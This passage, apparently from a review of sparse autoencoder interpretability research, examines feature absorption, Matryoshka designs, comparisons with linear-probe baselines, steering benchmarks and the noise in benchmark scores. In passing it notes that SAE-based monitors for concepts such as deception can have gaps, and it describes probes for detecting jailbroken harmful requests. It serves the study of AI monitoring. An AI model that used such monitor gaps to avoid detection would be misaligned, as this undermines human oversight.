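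A shared direction might still have no effect on the model's answer, so the researchers tested this by ablation, setting a latent to zero and measuring the change in output. Ablating the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter S far more than ablating any other. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model had been getting the first letter of "short" from the probe's direction within the latent, which a reader would not expect to find there.

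Their measure of absorption applies this test to many words:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single one and add another for as long as doing so raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate, for each of these words, how much each active latent raises the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average of the wrong ones.
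4. Count a case of absorption if the most important latent leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the data and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well.

The first step allows for feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In one autoencoder, "starts with L" had split into a latent for lowercase l and another for capital L. Chanin and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because both parts are easy to identify and together they cover the concept. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more worried, because if "punctuation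 mark" splits into commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for the general concept, which may be the one the model uses. Absorption is harder to notice than either kind of split, since the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity, varied widely from letter to letter, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. They plot these rates without stating an overall figure, but Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 on Gemma-2-2B for a later design, a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

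Bussmann and colleagues also saw the effect of dictionary width in a model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names including Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, because each name now had its own latent. The larger dictionary is better by the usual scores, but a monitor built on its "female" latent would miss Lily and Sue. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, with no spelling rule to help find them.

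### The absorption rate has already changed

The definition of absorption rate soon changed, so a falling rate is less useful as a progress metric than it looks. The 2024 version counts absorption only when one absorbing latent dominates and the main latents are completely inactive, so Chanin and colleagues expected it to undercount. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and ablation at the original word has little effect.

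They suggested a variant that replaces ablation with the share of the probe's direction that a latent supplies. If w is the probe's direction, x the activation, and latent i has activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, that share is

zᵢ(dᵢ · w) / (x · w)

SAEBench measures contributions in this way, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). Karvonen and colleagues also count partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents, because they found by manual inspection that the original measure missed both. These changes make the metric more complete and reduce the computation it needs, but they also mean that old and new scores are not directly comparable. The same autoencoder could score higher under the 2025 version than under the 2024 version, and the change in method could hide a real improvement. The newer version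 also no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses what the absorbing latent supplies.

The word itself now covers more than one thing. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for absorption in a family such as fruit, with members apple, banana and pear. Suppose k members are active at once, each adding the shared direction plus a direction of its own with length α, and each active latent costs λ. Using k specific latents costs λk and leaves no error. Using one shared latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

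λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active members and 1.33 for four. There is no threshold with one active member, so the formula does not apply to a case like "short". In the first-letter experiment, the specific latent survives and the general one is damaged, whereas here the specific latents disappear. On artificial data, trained TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. This is reasonably good support for the threshold, but the result cannot be added to a series of first-letter rates.

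### Matryoshka autoencoders and the cost of repair

The main remedy so far is the Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls. Training requires the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then requires the same of a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. It adds up the errors from every level. If the inner level in the worked example contains only the general latent, a faithful general latent leaves a squared error of 1 at that level on the input p + c. An absorbing one doesn't activate on that input and leaves an error of 2. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error at the inner level, where there is no specific latent to reduce it.

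Bussmann and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the same data as the standard designs, in the same order, and scored them with SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, the autoencoders had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. They also used one latent per letter on average for the first-letter concept, instead of three. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained against 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues expected the worse reconstruction, because splitting and absorbing general latents is one way a standard autoencoder gets its good score. When they put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the resulting loss was comparable at larger values of L0.

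*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identified a less visible drawback of Matryoshka training. If a dictionary is too narrow to give each feature its own latent, mixing part of a feature that has no latent into the latent of a related feature lowers reconstruction error. Suppose the worked example has only one latent. Pointing it along p leaves an average squared error of 0.100, all from the missing c. Tilting it to carry 0.11 of c for every unit of p lowers the error to 0.089. Training therefore tilts the latent, even though this makes it slightly wrong every time it fires.

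The same calculation for a specific feature present in 20% of cases gives a tilt of 0.24. In the toy model with that frequency, the trained latent had picked up about a quarter of the specific feature. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the tilted latent fires no more often than a correct one. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature.

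Hedging was measured in real autoencoders by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and comparing how far the old latents moved along the new directions with how far they moved along random ones. The old latents should move along the new directions only if they had been carrying pieces of the new features. On Gemma-2-2B the movement was greatest in narrow dictionaries, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary widens, so changing the width reduces one distortion but increases the other. The inner levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder also hedge, because they are narrow dictionaries.

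Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts it. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the inner levels less weight in training, so that the errors partly cancel. In a toy model with one inner level, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, making each level's weight about three-quarters of the next larger level's improved several SAEBench scores over both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka designs, and absorption stayed low. Scores on one test, spurious correlation removal, were better with heavier inner levels. That result should have agreed with targeted probe perturbation, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't. A single set of weights also can't balance the errors for every pair of features, because the pairs occur together at different rates.

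Another remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. The absorbing dictionary in the worked example requires p − c in the encoder and p in the decoder. A tied latent along p has a dot product of 1 with p + c, so it still activates under ReLU. In small toy models, tying restored the correct features. When the true directions overlapped, as they do in superposition, tying left some reconstruction error because the encoder could no longer adjust its weights to cancel interference between features.

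Tying the encoder and decoder doesn't fully prevent absorption, even in principle. If each input may use only its single strongest latent, a tied latent along (p + c)/√2 scores 1.41 on p + c while the general latent scores 1, so the general latent again fails to fire. Tying doesn't prevent hedging either, since hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike, and *Feature Hedging* demonstrates it in a tied autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues rule out hedging in *HiPACE* because their encoder and decoder directions nearly coincide, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94, but hedged latents would show the same alignment.

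### Shrinkage and the wrong number of latents

An L1 penalty of weight λ also shrinks each active latent by λ/2, which further favours absorption. On the input p + c, the faithful dictionary loses λ/2 along two directions, for a squared error of λ²/2, while the absorbing dictionary loses λ/2 along one, for an error of λ²/4. The absorbing dictionary can therefore have lower reconstruction error as well as being sparser.

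Later designs reduced shrinkage, but absorption persisted in the TopK autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues trained and in the JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope. Less shrinkage could improve the scores because it lowered reconstruction error, but the scores included no comparable measure of absorption.

L0 itself can be too high or too low, although the usual chart presents every level of sparsity as equally legitimate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial activations with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features that tend to occur together.

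The failure at low L0 is not caused by training getting stuck in a local minimum. In a smaller toy model with an average of two active features, training started from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8 and moved away from it. When L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the expected error. Raising L0 to the right value later in training did not fully repair the damage, but starting with L0 too high and lowering it did.

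For a language model, nobody knows the true L0, or whether there is a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features should resemble one another. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, it gave about the same L0 as the best sparse probing results. They infer that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse. That inference assumes that features in language models behave like those in the toy model, but the agreement with sparse probing, which uses labelled concepts, is some evidence for it.

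### Is this Goodhart's law?

Sharkey and colleagues treat absorption as a case of a proxy breaking down under optimisation pressure. The measurements partly fit that description, because absorption rises as dictionaries become sparser and wider. But Goodhart's law is usually used to warn against pushing a sound measure too far, whereas in the worked example the faithful dictionary scores worse at any positive sparsity penalty. Sparsity conflicts with interpretability as soon as one feature implies another, although the two agree when features occur independently. Of the four mechanisms described earlier, this is closest to the causal one, because sparse codes are often easier to read, but merging "starts with S" into "short" makes the code sparser without making anything easier to read.

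The distinction affects the remedy, since a smaller penalty would solve the problem if too much pressure were the only cause. Chanin and colleagues concluded that varying the dictionary's sparsity and size was unlikely to be enough, and the fixes that have worked best change the training objective.

Goodhart's law applies more directly to how researchers used the chart of reconstruction error against L0 to choose between designs. In the worked example, at an L0 of 1, the absorbing dictionary has an error of 0 and the faithful one has an error of 0.1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the equivalent comparison on their 50-feature model, between a dictionary of the true features restricted to an L0 of 5 and one trained at the same L0. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one, whose latents mixed features together, had 2.73. A researcher choosing by reconstruction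 error at that L0 would therefore have rejected a training method that recovered the true features perfectly.

The two standard numbers could not reveal absorption, since it left one unchanged and improved the other. It is a separate claim that choosing designs by those numbers also made absorption more common. This is plausible, because designs that absorb most efficiently do best on the chart, but a fair test would have to measure absorption in each design that researchers adopted and in the alternatives they rejected.

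### Signs of distortion in other metrics

The same checks carry over to metrics that have nothing to do with autoencoders. Several signs should make a reader suspicious:

- The reported score is also the training objective, or something that moves with it. Improvement then shows that training worked, and little else.
- A solution that is known to be bad scores well, or one known to be good scores badly. Someone can often build such a case by hand, as with the dictionary of true features. For a harmlessness score, the obvious candidate is a model that refuses every request.
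- The score improves with size or training pressure while a test with known answers gets worse. Wider dictionaries did this in SAEBench, with better loss recovered and more absorption.
- The supporting evidence consists of successes. Passages that activate a latent cannot reveal the passages on which it should have fired, so a reader should ask how many true cases it missed and whether the misses have something in common.
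- A repair that makes sense lowers the old score. Two points of explained variance would have been enough to reject the Matryoshka design if nobody had measured anything else.

Researchers can also start optimising for a new metric designed to catch the distortion. The absorption rate tests 26 letters and does not detect hedging, so a design chosen only for its low absorption rate may have moved the error somewhere the metric does not measure.

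## Comparing the method with a simple alternative: probing and steering

A lower absorption rate or a better reconstruction shows that one sparse autoencoder (SAE) has improved on another, but not that either is worth using. Someone who wants to detect deception in a model's activations can train a linear probe instead, which takes much less compute. A simple alternative run on the same task is called a baseline, and comparing SAEs with one tests whether they are useful rather than whether they are improving.

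In an invented example, a group tests the best available SAE each year on detecting one concept. It always uses that year's leading open model, and it trains a linear probe on the same data:

| Year | SAE accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| 2 | 75% | 85% | −10 points |
| 3 | 79% | 89% | −10 points |
| 4 | 83% | 93% | −10 points |

The SAE's accuracy rose 13 points in three years, but the probe's rose just as much, perhaps because newer models represent the concept more clearly. SAEs are therefore no closer to being the better choice, which a plot of the SAE's accuracy alone would not show. If the group had kept the same model and probe throughout, the gap between the two methods would have changed exactly as the SAE's accuracy did. Tracking the gap would then have added no information about the trend, though the gap's sign would still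 show which method was ahead.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argued that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve performance on a practical task where success is hard to fake. They chose probing and collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

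To build an SAE probe, they encoded the activation at the last token of each text with the SAE. They picked the k latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to those latents alone. They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to read and k = 128 for better performance.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. An SAE can only help by arranging the activation's information so that a classifier can find the concept with fewer or noisier examples. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected little benefit when data were plentiful, and they concentrated on harder conditions.

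They trained five baselines directly on the activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components, the few directions along which they vary most
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

Each baseline got ten settings of its tuning parameters. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

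If researchers train dozens of SAE probes and report the best test score, that score may beat the baseline by chance, even if none of the probes is better. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with what they call a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation examples, then scored it on separate test examples. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test scores is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs.

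| Condition | What they varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 proportions of "yes" examples, from 5% to 95% | No meaningful average gain at any proportion |
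| Label noise | 11 proportions of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with test texts that were translated, reworded or unusually hard | Often worse than logistic regression |

Adding SAE probes as an option can lower the average score because an SAE probe sometimes scores best on the validation examples by luck and then does worse on the test. In the last two conditions, the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, so choosing by validation score would have been misleading, and the researchers instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

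One of the shifted datasets shows why the SAE probes generalised poorly. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the test texts were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't activate on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank latents by relevance and dropped those that looked unrelated to the task. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

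### How a weak baseline creates an apparent advantage

A 2024 report led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only activations at the last token. When they tried the highest activation instead on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%.

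That comparison gave the SAE the whole text but the baseline only the end of it. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAE's win rate dropped to 8.7%. Without this added baseline, they would have recorded a ninefold improvement, more than half of which came from the weakness of the earlier baseline.

The result was similar when the researchers used SAEs to find faults in the datasets. One latent that separated human from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about authorship. But the researchers could also find this flaw by running the logistic regression on a large amount of ordinary text and checking which tokens scored highest.

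Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted about 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also identified many of the mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on them. This is an advantage for the SAE, but the evidence comes from one latent on one dataset.

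### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a task more closely related to safety. The task was to detect harmful requests in user prompts, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals. They labelled these requests "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked.

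The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts from two collections, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks added. Other prompts contained harmful text in an innocent task, such as counting its words. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the probes had not seen. The team expected SAE probes to do well here because, if "harmful intent" is a simple combination of a few concepts, a classifier limited to a few latents should learn those concepts and ignore accidental features of the training prompts.

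An ordinary linear probe on the activations instead generalized better than the SAE probes. Its AUC was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe using the best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

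The SAE's reconstructions lose some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on shifted ones. Average reconstruction error could not have shown this, because it counts all errors of the same size equally.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because the linear probe also benefited from data corrections that SAEs had helped the team make. While inspecting SAE latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. They thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

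They offered several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. Or it may represent the accidental features just as cleanly as the real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few latents does not make it more likely to use the real ones. Better SAEs would help with poorly learned or missing concepts, but might not help with the other two problems.

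The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and move to other topics, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. They also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning, known flaws such as absorption, and the scarcity of convincing successes. They kept SAEs as a tool for debugging datasets and investigating odd model behaviour.

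### Steering and concept detection in AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that its output expresses a chosen concept. With an SAE, a researcher increases the activation of one latent or adds its decoder direction to the activation. A very simple baseline, difference of means, needs only labelled examples:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

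steered activation = x + αw

Here x is the original activation and α sets the strength. The product of x and w can also be used to detect the concept, because it tends to be larger when the concept is present.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared such methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept. To score steering, another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

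score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any component makes the whole score zero. A fluent response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to every question.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
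|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best fits the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words, without the model | 0.914 | not tested |

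In detection, most of the SAE's deficit disappeared when it could use the same labelled examples as the other methods. Its first score was therefore low at least as much because the latents were poorly described as because the latents themselves were poor. The better SAE score was still barely above the score from counting words. Wu and colleagues note that the word counter exploits regularities in machine-written text, so the detection test may also be too easy to show much difference between the better methods.

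Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A researcher who used the probe as the only steering baseline would have concluded that SAEs were better at steering.

The results from the four layers also show that a method's score can stay almost the same while its gap to a baseline grows. Averaged over two layers of each model, the SAE's steering score was 0.16 on the smaller model and 0.17 on the larger. Prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07 because the larger model follows instructions better, so the SAE's deficit grew from 0.55 to 0.91.

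### Replications and partial reversals

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents respond to a pattern in the input, while others push the model towards particular words in the output, and few do both. Knowing that a latent activates on "primary" may therefore be little help in predicting what the model will write when that latent is amplified.

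They gave each latent an output score. They first identified the words that its decoder direction should favour, then amplified the latent while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measured how likely those words became. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
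| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over AxBench as nearly threefold, but part of it appeared when they reran the SAE without filtering. At layer 31, this rerun accounted for 0.247 of the 0.330 increase in the SAE's score. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain the increase before filtering. The baselines might also have scored higher in a rerun for either reason, but their scores came from the original paper. Filtering raised the SAE's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

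Filtering also changes the test, because it removes concepts along with their latents. In a separate experiment on randomly sampled latents, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filtered SAE was scored on the concepts it handles best, while the baselines were scored on all the concepts. The result supports the claim that some latents steer well, but a user who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent was removed.

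Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the SAE's lower scores in AxBench on the descriptions of its latents. They labelled latents with the tags people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the pairs in which the latent's activity best matched the tag. They also required a minimum output score, but this made only a modest difference. On several forums the SAE steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though overall it still did worse than prompting. When they tested 100 random latents with the old descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the better labels and selection probably account for much of the gain.

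Jørgensen and Hansen call the result a "partial rebuttal", which seems fair. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE was tested on concepts chosen because a latent matched them. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier and that LoRA might have improved on them too. The comparison between the SAE and prompting is more reliable because both were tested on the same concepts and instructions. The gap between them had mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the remaining deficit is mainly in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

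The newer study also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, testing 20 strengths on 20 instructions. It presents this as a departure from AxBench, but AxBench also reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, using 14 strengths and 10 instructions. The newer study did tune more thoroughly, so a fair comparison would give the trained baselines the same amount of tuning.

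Researchers now study how much effort that tuning takes. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone which latents would need the most steering. How close a latent's decoder direction was to its neighbours correlated with how strongly the latent had to be pushed, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.55. On one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the weights predicted whether a latent could be steered at all, but not how the responsive ones ranked. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. A steering score from 2025 may therefore underestimate what the same SAE can do with a better selection method, and any later improvement on that SAE would be due to the selection method.

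### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Another defence of SAEs is that probing and steering test the wrong thing. Both start with a concept the researcher has already named, whereas SAEs learn their latents without labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. The concept is an input when the researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs, but an output when they ask what makes readers click on a headline. That output might be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher did not know to look for.

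Peng and colleagues point out that the large negative studies covered only known concepts, and that several promising uses involve unknown ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't produce a list of candidate concepts. An SAE might therefore be useful for discovering concepts even if it never beats a probe at detecting them.

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected instead that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not specific to SAEs. He would accept a test in which people read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. He also thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where no labelled data can separate two explanations,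 such as whether a model reports what it believes or what its user believes.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it still counts against SAEs if probes work there and SAEs don't. The experiment is good evidence about which method to use for detecting harmful requests today, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's own concepts. Another commenter in the exchange with Marks suggested a better test of that match, which is to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. The model's own idea of harm might differ slightly from the labellers' and predict its behaviour better than theirs does.

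Discovery methods also need baselines. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers had to find out what was wrong with a model, and ordinary semantic search of its training data was a good alternative to SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals. A fair test could give each method the same texts and budget, then count how many of its proposed concepts still predict the outcome on new texts. Accuracy on a concept named in advance can't replace that count. Suitable baselines would include clustering and a language model asked to read samples and suggest explanations.

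### Recording the gap as a series

To turn these comparisons into a progress metric, a researcher can record the gap at each date in the same way:

1. Fix the task, including whether the concept is known in advance, and choose the strongest cheap method for it. For AxBench's known concepts, this is difference of means or a linear probe for detection and prompting for steering.
2. Give both methods the same labelled data, the same part of the text and a similar tuning budget. If the SAE can skip concepts it handles badly, drop those concepts from the baseline's score as well.
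3. Choose settings on validation data and score both methods once on the same test items.
4. Record both scores, the gap and its error, along with the model and the cost of each method.
5. When a stronger baseline appears, rerun it at the earlier dates. Otherwise the gap will widen suddenly even though the SAE has not changed.

The standard error of the average gap between the two scores should be calculated from the differences on individual datasets, because a hard dataset usually lowers both scores. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 across 100 datasets, the standard error is 0.05/√100, or 0.005, so a change of 0.003 in the gap from one year to the next would mean little.

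Saturation can also limit the gap. On DeepMind's harmful-intent test, the linear probe already scores so close to the maximum that a better SAE could match it but not beat it by a meaningful margin.

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to such a series by re-scoring eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They kept the language model, layer and dictionary width the same, and took each design's best average AUC at any L0. The designs span about 14 months, compared with about eight in SAEBench. With 16 latents and plentiful data, newer designs did slightly better relative to the baselines, but the trend was not statistically significant and the scatter was considerably larger than the gain. It is also unclear how reliably such probing scores can separate one SAE from another. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction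 loss may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks, as SAEBench's results had suggested.

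## Testing the benchmark itself: noise, random controls and known answers

Kantamneni and colleagues found that the scores of eight SAE designs varied widely on a probing test, so either the designs really differ or the test is noisy. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six SAEBench evaluations that tries to separate real differences from noise. The six are sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of SAEBench's original five.

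### Rerunning the benchmark on one autoencoder

The simplest check is to score the same SAE several times, changing only the random seed. The seed can affect which latents the evaluation samples and how its classifiers train, so any spread in the scores is noise from the benchmark. Chanin scored a Gemma Scope SAE five times this way, using one with about 65,000 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

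The spread gives a minimum reliable difference, which is the gap two SAEs must show, when evaluators score each of them once, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If one score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. Five runs provide only an estimate of σ, called s, so the calculation uses the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which allows for that uncertainty. Its 95% limit is 2.776:

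minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, which gives a threshold of 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.74, the difference is below this threshold, so a single run of each does not show that the second is better. If σ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77 and the threshold 0.025, so almost a third of the threshold comes from estimating σ from only five runs.

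| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
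| SCR, 500 latents switched off | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents switched off | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The noise ranged from about 0.1% of the score for sae-probes to 39% for TPP with 10 latents switched off, its usual setting. At that setting, TPP's mean score is smaller than its minimum reliable difference.

The thresholds apply most directly to the SAE that Chanin tested. He repeated the exercise on three other SAEs and estimates that s varies by up to about twofold. But for SCR with 500 latents switched off, s was 0.060 on an SAE for GPT-2 small, nearly three times the value in the table.

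Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, it becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. The audit's figures are 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its formula and would count too many chance differences as real.

### Separating similar autoencoders

Rerunning an evaluation does not reveal how much the score would change if someone trained the SAE again. To measure that, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, from different seeds. The variants differed only in how many inner levels each training step sampled, from one to four. This is the kind of small choice that papers on SAE design often compare. He scored every SAE at several points in training and split the variance of each metric into three parts:

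share due to the variant = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot)

V_variant is the variance between the variants' average scores, V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V_snapshot is the variance within a single run. When he simulated pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials, so he treated anything above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference.

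Only 7 of 34 metrics passed. Four were what Chanin calls core reconstruction metrics, although one of these is the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Sparse probing with one latent had a share of 0.05, and 71% of its variance came from the training seed. If a researcher trained each variant once and compared them on that metric, the differences would mostly come from the seed.

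The four variants may be almost equally good, in which case failing to separate them is not a flaw in a metric, but they differ consistently in at least one respect, because mean squared error ranked them in the same order for all three seeds. The test also penalizes metrics that rise steadily during training, since it counts the rise as variation within a run. Another twelve metrics had shares between 0.10 and 0.20, which noise alone would exceed only about 2% of the time, so some of them probably carry a weak signal.

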